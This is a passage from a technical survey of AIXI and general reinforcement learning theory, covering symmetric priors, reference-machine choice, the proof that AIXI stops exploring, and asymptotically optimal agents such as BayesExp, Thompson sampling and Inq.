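One can also ask for a prior that gives the score a sensible neutral point. A *symmetric* prior gives each environment the same weight as its mirror image, which replaces every reward $r$ by $1-r$ and is otherwise identical. A policy that acts at random behaves the same way in both environments, so its values in the two add up to 1 and its score is exactly 1/2.

The same holds for any policy that ignores its rewards. Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 1 and lever B always gives 0. In the mirror image, these rewards are swapped. A policy that always pulls A has a value of 1 in the original environment and 0 in the mirror image, an average of 0.5. A policy that tries A first and switches to B if A gives 0 has values of 1 and 0.95 (with $\gamma=0.95$), an average of 0.975. So a score above 1/2 is evidence that the policy makes some use of its rewards.

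Symmetry also blocks the simplest way of rigging the score against AIXI. If AIXI's first action leads to hell in an environment of large weight, then it leads to heaven in another environment of the same weight. But the rigging needs only one more step. Suppose AIXI's second action is $a$ if its first reward was 1, and $b$ if its first reward was 0. Build an environment in which the first reward is always 1, after which $a$ leads to hell and $b$ to heaven. In its mirror image the first reward is always 0, after which $a$ leads to heaven and $b$ to hell:

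| Policy | Value in the environment | Value in its mirror image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI: $a$ after reward 1, $b$ after reward 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Always $a$ | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| $b$ after reward 1, $a$ after reward 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.975 |

If the pair has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores below 0.04, while acting at random still scores 0.5. If AIXI's second action doesn't depend on the first reward, the same construction works at a later step, with a smaller effect. A symmetric prior fixes the middle of the scale but doesn't determine how the other policies rank.

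### A practical test on one small machine

The theoretical problem may matter little in practice if any simple machine, chosen without intending to favor particular agents, gives sensible scores. Legg and Veness (2011) tried one such machine in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. It runs BF, a programming language with only eight instructions, in which random symbols nearly always form a valid program. They added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance.

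The test generates programs at random and uses each one as an environment. A program reads the agent's latest actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. Short programs are generated more often than long ones, so the sampling itself weights environments by simplicity, and the test doesn't need to compute Kolmogorov complexity. The agent's score is its average result over the sample. One random bit at the start of each program determines whether the sign of all rewards is reversed. This makes the prior symmetric, and an agent that acts at random scores 0.

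Since some programs never halt, the test discards any that needs more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action. About 90% stay within the limit. The test also discards programs that never read the agent's actions or never write anything. Not all the remaining environments are trivial. Many of the programs have 20 symbols or more, and Legg and Veness could not make sense of many of those with about 30 symbols by inspection.

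They compared six agents:

- Random, which chooses every action by chance.
- Freq, which keeps the average reward of each action, ignores observations and mostly repeats the best action.
- Q(0) and Q(λ), two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Q(λ) includes Q(0) as a special case.
- HLQ(λ), a version of Q(λ) that adjusts its own learning rate.
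- MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that learns a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

In episodes of 100,000 steps, the scores rose in this order, with Random scoring 0 and MC-AIXI scoring highest. Each agent faced 10,000 sampled programs, except MC-AIXI, which was too slow for that many. Because average rewards lie between −100 and 100, the standard error for 10,000 programs is at most 1 point. In shorter episodes, all scores fell and MC-AIXI no longer scored highest, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. The other agents kept their order. In separate runs of 50,000 steps, MC-AIXI scored higher the more futures it simulated before each action, but letting its model look back further than 8 symbols did not clearly improve its score.

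Legg and Veness then varied the machine by changing the number of tape symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, using more cells for each observation, swapping the order of observation and reward, and raising the computing limit. More symbols and larger observations slowed learning, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

This result is encouraging but quite limited. All of the variants are close relatives of one machine. Legg and Veness call the result "one data point", although they take some hope from the fact that BF was "the first and only reference machine that we tried". Their standard of success was that agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher, so the test confirms that BF's scores match their expectations for six algorithms. It doesn't address the dogmatic prior, which affects an agent through the agent's own beliefs, since nobody gave MC-AIXI a bad prior to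 see whether it would recover.

The paper also claims that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score highly on any reference machine if they can first train on sample environments. The later results put this in doubt, because a dogmatic prior would make AIXI follow its assigned policy during training too.

Legg and Veness also say that a reference machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favor environments built from lists, and one resembling Prolog would favor logical rules. They add that a more complex machine could have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. The score would then measure how well an agent copes with something like the real world.

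### Whether any choice can be justified

Philosophers have had the same debate about prediction, where a bad reference machine does less harm. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) reconstructs an argument for preferring short programs and finds that it does not justify the preference. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictor prefers short programs and converges on the right predictions for every computable source, so preferring simplicity seems to be a reliable method. The reliability comes from the assumption that a computable process generates the data.

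*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) supports this with a theorem about coins. In the usual construction, fair coin flips write the program, so every 10-bit program has a probability of about 0.001. With a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of ten 1s has a probability of 0.35 and a program of ten 0s has a probability of $10^{-10}$, so length no longer determines a program's weight. Yet if the machine can vary, the biased coin yields exactly the same class of priors as the fair one. The convergence theorem holds for all of these priors, whichever sources they favor, because each gives every computable source some positive weight.

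The theorem therefore gives no way to distinguish a natural machine from what Neth calls a "gruesome" one. The word comes from Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a color term that applies to things already observed if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, but the next one will be green if we extrapolate "green" and blue if we extrapolate "grue". Similarly, after ten zeros, a predictor that uses a natural machine expects another zero, while one that uses a machine on which "ten zeros, then ones" has a very short program expects a one. Both have the same record up to that point, so past success gives no reason to prefer either machine.

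Critics of Solomonoff's method object that the choice of reference machine is arbitrary and that no program can compute the prior. Defenders usually reply that different machines almost surely converge to the same predictions as data accumulate, and that programs can approximate the prior. Neth argues that these two replies are incompatible, because computable approximations need not converge to one another.

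The proof uses an argument by Hilary Putnam from 1963. For any computable prior, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the prior gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the prior is, but the prior never learns to predict it. For example, if the prior treats every bit as a fair coin toss, the sequence can be all zeros, and after a million of them the prior still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2. A second computable prior, which starts with even odds between a fair coin and a source that emits only zeros, gives the next zero a probability above 0.999 after ten zeros, so the two priors will disagree forever. One could admit only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but then all of them would miss some computable patterns, which a universal prior was meant to avoid.

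Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior at all, since everything the agent does has to come from some computable process. This responds to the possible objection that the approximations are only calculating tools and that the uncomputable prior is what one really believes.

Sterkenburg argues that "approximate Solomonoff's predictor" is hardly useful advice, because any computable prediction method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and computing limit. This parallels the result that AIXI can come close to any computable policy. Reasons for preferring one machine would make the advice useful, but Sterkenburg notes that such reasons "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner expect some patterns rather than others.

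The natural reply is that every learner needs such a bias, so AIXI is no worse off than any other. Neth grants that the dilemma raises no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who never expected a prior to be free of personal assumptions. Sterkenburg advises accepting that a computable learner must have a bias and working out which kinds of data that bias suits. This seems right, and it means that nobody can justify a reference machine without assuming something about the world. People justify scientific models this way all the time, but justifying AIXI this way means giving up Hutter's claim that it is *unbiased*.

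The two standard replies each work on their own for prediction, but the first is not enough for an agent, because a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever trying the actions that would correct it. Anyone who defends a particular machine therefore also has to show that AIXI explores enough when it uses that machine.

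## AIXI can stop exploring before it finds the best policy

No reference machine makes AIXI explore enough to learn the best behavior in every computable environment. Orseau proved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), refuting Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. The theorem covers every Bayes-optimal agent with a universal *static* prior, which the designer fixes at the start and which changes only with observations. Orseau extended the work in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

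AIXI eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter found this "somewhat surprising", because researchers usually assume that a Bayesian agent chooses in a principled way between using its best-known action and testing others. AIXI does so by testing another action only if, according to its beliefs, the expected benefit outweighs the reward it would give up. At some point it judges that further tests aren't worthwhile, and it may never explore again.

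### An action that may start to pay

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions and no observations apart from the rewards. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 forever or gives 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. Counting steps from 0, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to "0 forever" and probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i$, which is 1/4 for step 0 and 1/12 for step 1. The discount is $\gamma = 0.9$.

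An agent that never tries action 1 has a value of 0.5. If it tries action 1 at step 0 and goes back to action 0 after a failure, its value is

$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac34\cdot 0.9\cdot 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

so a Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early in its life.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later ones had a total prior probability of 1/204, against 1/2 for "never", so the probability that action 1 never pays is now 102/103. It stays there while the agent takes action 0, which reveals nothing about action 1. At any later step, another test is worth at most

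$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\cdot 1\approx 0.455,$$

where 0.45 is the value of missing one reward and then returning to action 0. That is less than 0.5, so the agent never tests again. If action 1 starts to pay at step 200, the agent earns half of the available reward from then on.

Cohen and colleagues don't work out the Bayes-optimal policy, but one can find it by calculating backward from the point where no further test can be worthwhile. As long as action 1 keeps failing, the agent tests it exactly three times:

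| Step of the test | Chance of success | Chance, after a failure, that action 1 will ever pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 25% |
| 7 | 17% | 10% |
| 106 | 9.2% | 0.9% |

The agent waits until step 1 because the delay raises the first test's chance of success from 1/4 to 1/3. A last test breaks even if its chance of success is 1/11, or 9.1%. After a failure at step 8 or later, the chance that action 1 will ever succeed is at most 1/11, so no further test can break even.

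Unlike the dogmatic prior, this prior contains no hell and does not punish the agent for departing from a policy. A failed test loses the agent one reward of 1/2, and the agent starts out with even odds that action 1 will eventually yield twice the reward of action 0. The policy also does well by the agent's own estimate, with a value of about 0.63. The prior probability that action 1 starts yielding rewards only after the last test is 1 in 216.

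A more patient agent stops testing later. With $\gamma=0.999$, the break-even chance falls to 1/1001, and the agent may keep testing until a failure at step 998 or later. If the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, the agent never stops testing for good in this example, because a single step takes up a shrinking share of the horizon. An agent that last failed at step 100 finds another test worthwhile soon after step 200. A proof for all the usual discount functions therefore needs an environment where the agent must give up more reward for each test as it gets older.

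### The proof for every prior

Leike gives a full proof built on such an environment, $\mu$. One action, "exploit", always gives a reward of 1/2. The other, "explore", leads into a corridor with no reward and eventually back to the start. If the agent enters at step $t$, the corridor lasts $H_t(1/t)$ steps, long enough that at most $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight lies beyond it. A corridor entered at step 100 lasts 90 steps for $\gamma = 0.95$ and 9,900 steps for $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$. In both cases, the agent's value on entering is at most 0.01.

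Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often in $\mu$. Its true value when it enters the corridor would then shrink toward zero, and by on-policy convergence, its own estimate of that value would too.

But the estimate can't fall that far. Let $w$ be the prior weight of $\mu$. Since $\mu$ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, its weight never drops below $w$. The agent could always exploit forever, which pays 1/2 if $\mu$ is true, so its best option is worth at least $w/2$ by its own estimate:

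$$V^*_\xi(h)\;\ge\; w\cdot\tfrac12 .$$

If $w = 2^{-20}$, this floor is about one in two million. A corridor that the agent enters after about step two million has a true value below the floor. The agent would enter it only by overestimating the value of what follows, and on-policy convergence allows only finitely many overestimates of any fixed size. So there is a step $t_0$ after which AIXI never explores.

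Now define a second environment $\nu$ that behaves like $\mu$ until $t_0$, after which "explore" leads straight to heaven. AIXI sees the same percepts in $\nu$ as in $\mu$ and does the same things. It earns 1/2 forever where 1 is available:

$$V^*_\nu(h_t)-V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\nu(h_t)=\tfrac12\quad\text{for all } t\ge t_0 .$$

The average gap therefore also tends to 1/2, and AIXI fails the weak criterion along with the strong one.

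The program for $\nu$ consists of the program for $\mu$, the finite number $t_0$, and an instruction to change the outcome, so $\nu$ is computable and has been among AIXI's hypotheses from the start. AIXI's observations never favor $\mu$ over $\nu$, but AIXI still does not explore, because the chance of reaching heaven is too small to justify the reward it would lose by exploring.

The argument holds for every prior because the corridor keeps getting longer. If each test lost AIXI only one reward, a dogmatic prior could hold it to a policy that tries the other action at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever. But the threat of hell can only hold AIXI to a policy that has some value, and in $\mu$ each new exploration has less value than the last. The argument also holds for a growing horizon, because however far ahead the agent looks, the corridor takes up nearly all of that future.

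The proof makes three assumptions about the discount function. The weights must have a finite sum, as before. Some weight must always remain on future rewards, since an agent with a finite lifetime has no behavior in the limit. The weights must also be computable, because the program for $\mu$ has to calculate the length of each corridor. Lattimore and Hutter note that all the well-known discount functions, including geometric ones, are computable.

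### Why a better prior does not help

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* attributes AIXI's failure to converge on optimal behavior to a bad choice of universal prior, citing both Orseau's papers and the dogmatic prior. That explanation fits only the dogmatic prior, an example of a universal prior that makes AIXI fail even in very easy environments. A sensible choice of universal machine may well avoid such priors. But Orseau proved that every universal prior makes AIXI fail in at least one computable environment, so no choice of machine can prevent that.

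The environment in which AIXI does badly depends on the prior, because the prior determines when AIXI stops exploring. If AIXI explores for the last time at step 1,000, it misses a change at step 2,000. With a different prior, it might explore until step 5,000, find that change, and miss a later one. The theorem does not imply that AIXI does badly in most environments, or in any that people care about. Hutter's conjecture concerned all computable environments, so one exception for each prior was enough to refute it.

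AIXI can also learn to act almost optimally from a history produced by another policy, if that policy explores enough, so the failure is not one of inference. Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies can apply to such a history. Leike calls the theorem "a source of great confusion", because Hutter's 2005 book is not explicit about which policy produces the history. In the example with action 1, suppose another policy tests the action at every step and then hands control to AIXI. If action 1 starts to give reward at step 200 and AIXI takes over at step 250, AIXI will have the right answer.

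Exploring up to a fixed step $T$ and then following AIXI doesn't solve this problem, because for every $T$ some computable environment changes later. With $T = 150$, AIXI takes over after 150 failures and never tries action 1 again. Leike points out that the agent can't tell when to switch, since the right time depends on the environment it is trying to identify.

### Whether to blame AIXI or the criterion

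Orseau considers AIXI's behavior, though suboptimal in this sense, "still the most rational one". That is correct given AIXI's beliefs. In the example, AIXI expects a test after step 106 to lose about 0.05 in reward and gain less than 0.005. An agent that kept testing to satisfy the criterion would give up reward that it expects to get.

Leike and Hutter criticize weak asymptotic optimality itself because it demands excessive exploration, including exploration the agent knows to be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues write that stopping exploration "seems like reasonable behavior" when a test may lose the agent far more than one reward. Sunehag and Hutter argue in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* that no agent can be sure of performing well in a fully general setting.

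Hutter argued early on that one cannot blame a Bayes-optimal agent for failing at tasks that no policy can solve. This argument does not excuse AIXI's failure to achieve weak asymptotic optimality, because some agents with added exploration do achieve it, at least under geometric discounting. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, observes that some notions of optimality are too strong for any agent to achieve and others, such as Pareto optimality, are too weak to be useful. Weak asymptotic optimality under geometric discounting falls in between, since it is achievable but excludes many policies, including AIXI's.

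Defending AIXI as rational also means taking its prior and discount function as given, although a designer chose both. Suppose the designer of the agent in the example cares equally about each of the first million steps. Another test at step 1,000 gives up at most half a unit of reward and has a 0.8% chance of showing that action 1 now gives more reward, which would add about 500,000 units over the remaining steps. The expected gain is roughly 4,000 units, but the agent still doesn't run the test, because with $\gamma=0.9$ it gives almost no weight to rewards more than 50 steps away. Leike and Hutter similarly argue that an agent that discounts has to start exploiting before it has explored enough to shed the bias of its prior.

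*From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as an agent that "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough. This fits the example, where the agent becomes more than 99% sure that action 1 will never give a reward. In general, though, how sure AIXI has to be depends on how much reward it risks by exploring. In Leike's environment, AIXI would lose nearly all its reward if exploring at step 100 failed, so it would not explore even with a 49% chance of reaching heaven.

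The theorem shows that a universal prior and correct reasoning are not together enough to ensure that an agent eventually acts well in every environment, but it doesn't show that AIXI is irrational.

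## Which agents learn to act optimally in every computable environment

AIXI fails both criteria of asymptotic optimality because it stops exploring, so the natural repair is an agent that explores more. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved that in the class of all deterministic computable environments, no deterministic policy meets the strong criterion. They also proved that the discount function determines whether any policy meets the weak one. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs a randomizing policy that meets the strong criterion, which Leike and Hutter had still listed as impossible to meet in 2015.

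### Three impossibility proofs

The first part of the 2011 theorem is that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount function is computable. The proof starts from an environment $\mu$ with two actions, "up", which always gives a reward of 1/2, and "down", which gives a reward of 0. Call a run of "down" *long* if it covers more than a quarter of the discount weight that remains when it starts. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a run of six steps is long.

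At the start of a long run, the agent's value is at most $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34 = \tfrac38$, whereas always playing "up" has value $\tfrac12$. If a policy made long runs infinitely often, its value would fall at least $\tfrac18$ short of the optimum infinitely often, and so would not converge to it. Any strongly optimal policy must therefore make no long runs after some step $T$.

Now let a second environment $\nu$ behave like $\mu$ until step $T$. From then on, a long run of "down" unlocks a better reward: the last step of the run pays 1, and so does every later "down". The policy never makes such a run after $T$, so it sees the same rewards in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, and its value stays at or below 1/2. An agent that played only "down" would get at least 3/4 (about 0.77 with $\gamma=0.95$). Hence

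$$V^*_\nu(h_t)-V^\pi_\nu(h_t)\;\ge\;\tfrac34-\tfrac12=\tfrac14\quad\text{for all } t\ge T.$$

The discount function must be computable because the program for $\nu$ has to compute how many steps count as a long run. The rest of the argument does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it applies even to agents that work nothing like AIXI.

The second part is that no computable policy meets even the weak criterion, whatever the discount function. If a program computes the policy, an environment can run that program and give a reward of 0 for the action it prescribes and 1 for the other action. The policy then has a value of 0 at every step, although a value of 1 was available. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple change extends the argument to programs that use randomness. For example, the environment can estimate the probability of each action to within 0.01 and reward only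 the one with the lower estimate, so the agent's expected reward at each step is at most 0.51.

Lattimore and Hutter did not find this part very worrying. The environment in the proof is about as complex as the policy and is constructed only to make it fail, so the result matters mostly in an adversarial world, such as one where another learning agent tries to outwit the first. They also noted that in some smaller, but still large, classes of environments, a program with a random number generator can meet the weak criterion.

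The third part concerns the discount function $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, under which an agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. With this discount, no deterministic policy, computable or not, meets even the weak criterion. This time "up" gives reward 1/2 and "down" gives reward 1/4. Suppose a policy plays "down" from step $t$ to step $2t$ for infinitely many $t$. During the first half of each run, its value is at least 1/16 below the optimum. That half makes up a quarter of the first $2t$ steps, so the average gap is at least 1/64 at the end of every run. A weakly optimal policy can therefore make only finitely many such runs.

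The second environment then rewards the runs that the policy has given up. After the last one, a run of "down" from any step $t$ to step $2t$ unlocks a reward of 1 for "down". Playing only "down" would be worth at least 5/8, because half of the remaining weight earns 1/4 and the other half earns 1. The policy gets at most 1/2, so it falls short by at least 1/8 at every late step. (One line of the printed definition pays 1/2 for "down" where the calculation needs "up", but this is only a slip.)

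The two discount functions require experiments of different lengths. At step 1,000,000, an agent with $\gamma=0.95$ still needs only six steps to find out whether a long run of "down" unlocks anything, so it can repeat the test now and then without using much of its time. An agent with the other discount function needs a million steps, as many as it has already taken, so its experiments can never become a small share of its lifetime.

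### Bursts of random exploration

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter did find a policy that meets the weak criterion. The agent's model is the first environment that fits its history in a list of all deterministic computable environments. The agent usually takes the best action according to that model, but at each step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it starts a burst of random actions that lasts $\log t$ steps.

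The proof first shows that the agent changes its model only finitely often. The agent permanently discards any environment that has made a wrong prediction, and it never moves past the true environment, which has a finite position in the list. Suppose that acting on the final model kept losing reward on average. Then at infinitely many steps, a fixed number $h$ of truly optimal actions would produce a percept that contradicts the model. Infinitely many bursts begin at such steps, and each one that is long enough has the same small chance of taking those actions. With probability 1 some burst does and refutes the model, so acting on the final model can't keep losing reward on average.

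The agent explores rarely. The expected number of random actions in the first $n$ steps is roughly $(\ln n)^2/2$, which is about 95 in the first million.

The guaranteed learning is extremely slow, however. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a model that loses 0.1 on average, the proof relies on a burst that gets 73 actions in a row right. Bursts do not last that long until about step $10^{31}$, and if there are two actions to choose from, each burst then has a $2^{-73}$ chance of getting all 73 right.

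A burst must be long because single random actions would rarely produce six "downs" in a row. Leike states more generally that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon. An agent can do this and still meet the weak criterion as long as the bursts become rare.

Lattimore and Hutter note that a fixed sequence of bits can replace their agent's coin tosses if it passes every computable test of randomness. The policy is then deterministic and still weakly optimal. This does not contradict the second part of their theorem, because no program can produce such a sequence.

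### BayesExp and Thompson sampling

The 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, where one wrong prediction refutes a model. Two later agents use Bayesian beliefs to handle environments that involve chance.

BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, combines AIXI with exploration that aims at information. The *information gain* from a series of percepts $h'$ after history $h$ measures how much it changes the agent's beliefs:

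$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid hh')\,\log\frac{w(\nu\mid hh')}{w(\nu\mid h)},$$

where $w(\nu\mid h)$ is the weight of environment $\nu$ after history $h$. An experiment that settles a question with even odds yields 1 bit. If the agent is already 99% sure of the answer, the expected gain is only 0.08 bits.

According to *AIXIjs*, BayesExp calculates at each step the most information it could expect to gain if that were its only goal. If the amount is above a threshold, the agent explores for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise it acts as AIXI would. The threshold falls slowly to zero, so the expected information gain from any question that remains open eventually exceeds it.

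In the earlier example of an action that may start to give reward, AIXI never tests the action again after step 106, but BayesExp does once the threshold is low enough. For suitable discount functions, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in every countable class of environments.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a simpler agent that adapts a 1933 method for choosing between levers. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again.

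The drawn environment can be wrong in two ways. If it promises too much, the agent acts on the promise, gets less reward than predicted and learns from the disappointment. If it promises too little, its policy may never reveal the mistake. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent sometimes draws it, or one much like it, and then earns more than the pessimistic environments predicted. Both kinds of error lose weight over time. (Where chance is involved, a disappointment may just be bad luck, and the actual proof takes a different, statistical route.)

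The theorem is that the *expected* gap tends to zero in every environment $\mu$ of the class:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\right]\to 0 .$$

This property, asymptotic optimality *in mean*, allows serious mistakes forever as long as they become less and less probable, while the weak criterion allows them as long as they take up a vanishing share of the time. Neither property implies the other, and Leike and colleagues explicitly left open whether Thompson sampling meets the weak criterion. Cohen and colleagues call Thompson sampling weakly asymptotically optimal in their 2019 and 2020 papers, but the 2016 proof does not establish that.

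Thompson sampling does not meet the strong criterion. Leike and colleagues show this with an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and the other leads to a side state without reward. From there the agent can turn back or go further, again without reward. In other environments of the class, a path to a higher reward opens beyond the side state after some step. The agent can never rule out that the path has opened since it last looked, so it draws such an environment infinitely often. Each time, it commits to the detour for a whole horizon. When the path is in fact closed, going on from the side state instead of turning back lowers the agent's value by at least $(\gamma-\gamma^2)/2$, or about 0.024 with $\gamma=0.95$, and this loss does not shrink over time.

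Thompson sampling can do badly at the start even though it is optimal in the limit. Leike and colleagues describe a set of levers in which the first gives a reward of 0.99, one unknown lever among 1,000 others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With $\gamma=0.95$, a Bayes-optimal agent keeps pulling the first lever and loses 10 units of reward over 1,000 steps compared with always pulling the best one. Thompson sampling loses about 500 units because it tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one. With another prior, Thompson sampling can come close to AIXI. If the prior gives 99% of its weight to the universal mixture, the agent draws the mixture 99% of the time and then does what AIXI would do. It can therefore get arbitrarily close to the maximum Legg–Hutter score and still be asymptotically optimal in mean.

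The 2016 paper also bounds an agent's *regret*, the total undiscounted reward it loses compared with the best policy for its environment. In the mirror-image pair of heaven and hell, regret can grow by 1 at every step. Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is *recoverable*: if an agent behaves as badly as possible for $t$ steps and then switches to the best policy, the difference between its value and the value it would have had without the mistakes tends to zero as $t$ grows. Under that assumption, and some conditions on the discount function, the regret per step of Thompson sampling tends to zero.

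Geometric discounting satisfies those conditions but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy, because the horizon stays the same length and recovery would have to get faster and faster. The discount function $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ avoids this problem because its horizon grows, from about 600 steps at step 10,000 to about 6,000 at step 1,000,000, which gives the agent more and more time to recover.

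### How random choice makes strong optimality possible

The first 2011 proof needs a step $T$ after which the policy makes no more long runs of "down", but a policy that randomizes may have no such step. For example, an agent with $\gamma=0.95$ could play "down" with probability $t^{-1/6}$ at step $t$ and "up" otherwise, and switch to "down" for good if "down" ever gives reward 1. At step 1,000,000 the probability is 10%, so the agent's value in $\mu$ is within 0.05 of the optimum. This holds even if it has just played "down" five times in a row, because it decides afresh at each step and will probably play "up" next. The gap keeps shrinking as the probability falls.

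But with probability 1, the agent still makes infinitely many long runs, because the probability of six "downs" in a row around step $t$ is about $1/t$, and the sum of these probabilities over successive blocks of six steps is infinite. In $\nu$ it therefore eventually unlocks the reward, however late $T$ is. It meets the strong criterion in both environments.

That agent suits only one example. The general solution by Cohen, Catt and Hutter is the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, which chooses both how often to explore and what to try according to how much it can learn. Inq considers *expeditions* of every length $m$. An expedition is the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain at the time it begins. At each step, and for each expedition that could now be under way, Inq takes the expedition's next action with probability

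$$\rho=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\cdot\text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The first term only ensures that the probabilities add up to at most 1. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the action that AIXI would take after the same history.

The proof that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal has four steps:

1. There is only a finite amount of information to gain. Inq's prior gives an environment a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$ for some small $\varepsilon>0$, slightly less than usual for complex environments, which makes its entropy finite. The entropy limits how much the agent can expect to learn over its whole life.
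2. For each length $m$, the probability of exploring tends to zero. If it kept returning to some level $\delta$, Inq would each time have a chance of at least $\delta^m$ of completing an expedition with an expected gain of at least $\delta/\eta$. The total expected gain would then be infinite.
3. Since the first term in the formula does not change over time, the probability can tend to zero only if the expected information gain does. In the limit, then, even the most informative plan of $m$ steps has almost nothing to teach. The agent's predictions for the next $m$ steps become accurate for every course of action, including those it doesn't take.
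4. If the horizon is bounded, rewards beyond some fixed number of steps hardly matter. The action that looks best to Inq is then nearly the best in fact, and Inq takes it with a probability that tends to 1.

AIXI fails at the third step. Its predictions become accurate only for the actions it takes, since nothing gives it a chance of trying other actions.

Inq makes a new random choice at every step rather than committing to a whole expedition. Each step of an expedition has a probability of at most 1/252, so a six-step expedition has at best about one chance in $2.6\times10^{14}$ of being completed. An agent that committed to long expeditions would have its value drop infinitely often, as happens with Thompson sampling, though Cohen and colleagues admit that Inq's approach may seem inefficient.

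This result supersedes the 2015 conclusion that strong asymptotic optimality is impossible. Leike's 2016 thesis had already noted that the 2011 theorem holds only for deterministic policies, and the paper on Thompson sampling from the same year called the question open for randomized policies. But Inq is no more computable than AIXI, and it achieves optimality by testing everything, including actions that may do permanent harm.

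Cohen and colleagues also tested an approximation of Inq in small grid worlds, where an agent has to find a cell that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. They averaged the results over 50 simulations with $\gamma=0.99$. On a 10 by 10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well. On a 20 by 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, which often sampled an environment whose reward was too far away for its six-step planner to find, and then moved at random. The experiment suggests that seeking information is a practical way to explore. It provides little evidence about the difference between the strong and weak criteria, because exploring well in a grid world just means visiting new cells.

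### What the horizon allows

How far ahead an agent looks determines which of these guarantees it can have:

| Agent | Criterion it meets | Condition on the effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with random bursts (2011) | Weak, in deterministic environments | Constant |
| BayesExp | Weak | Grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | None |
| Inq | Strong | Bounded |

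Cohen and colleagues doubt that Inq would still be strongly optimal with an unbounded horizon. Inq's predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps ahead, but the number of steps that matter might grow faster than the number Inq can predict accurately. They "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

The environments from the third 2011 proof do not settle the question, because a randomizing policy can handle them too. Suppose an agent with $\gamma_t=1/(t(t+1))$ starts playing "down" each time its age doubles, in chunks that last a tenth of its age at that point. After each chunk it tosses a coin to decide whether to continue, so it completes all ten chunks, doubling its age again, with probability 1/512. At any moment, its expected remaining time playing "down" is less than two chunks. Two chunks carry at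 most a fifth of the remaining weight, and playing "down" loses only 1/4, so the agent loses at most about 0.05 in value. If the agent uses more and shorter chunks as it ages, but increases their number slowly enough, this loss tends to zero and the agent still completes infinitely many full runs. This policy works only for that family of environments and is extremely slow, but it shows that the third part of the theorem, like the first, depends on ruling out random choice.

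The designer chooses the discount function, and Lattimore and Hutter call choosing it well a major philosophical challenge. Omitting discounting, as Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure does, would not help. Lattimore and Hutter observe that without discounting, all their negative results still hold but their positive one no longer does.

### Why Hutter's self-optimizing theorem does not rescue AIXI

If Inq learns to act optimally in every computable environment, Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies seems to imply that AIXI does too. The proof of that theorem rests on an inequality that holds for any rival policy $\tilde\pi$:

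$$w_\mu\left(V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu\right)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\left(V^*_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\right).$$

The left side is AIXI's weighted shortfall in one environment, which is at most the sum of its weighted shortfalls over all environments. AIXI has the highest weighted average value, so no policy has a smaller sum. If another policy's sum is 0.01 and the true environment has a weight of 1/8, AIXI's shortfall there is at most 0.08. If the other policy's shortfall tends to zero in every environment, so does AIXI's.

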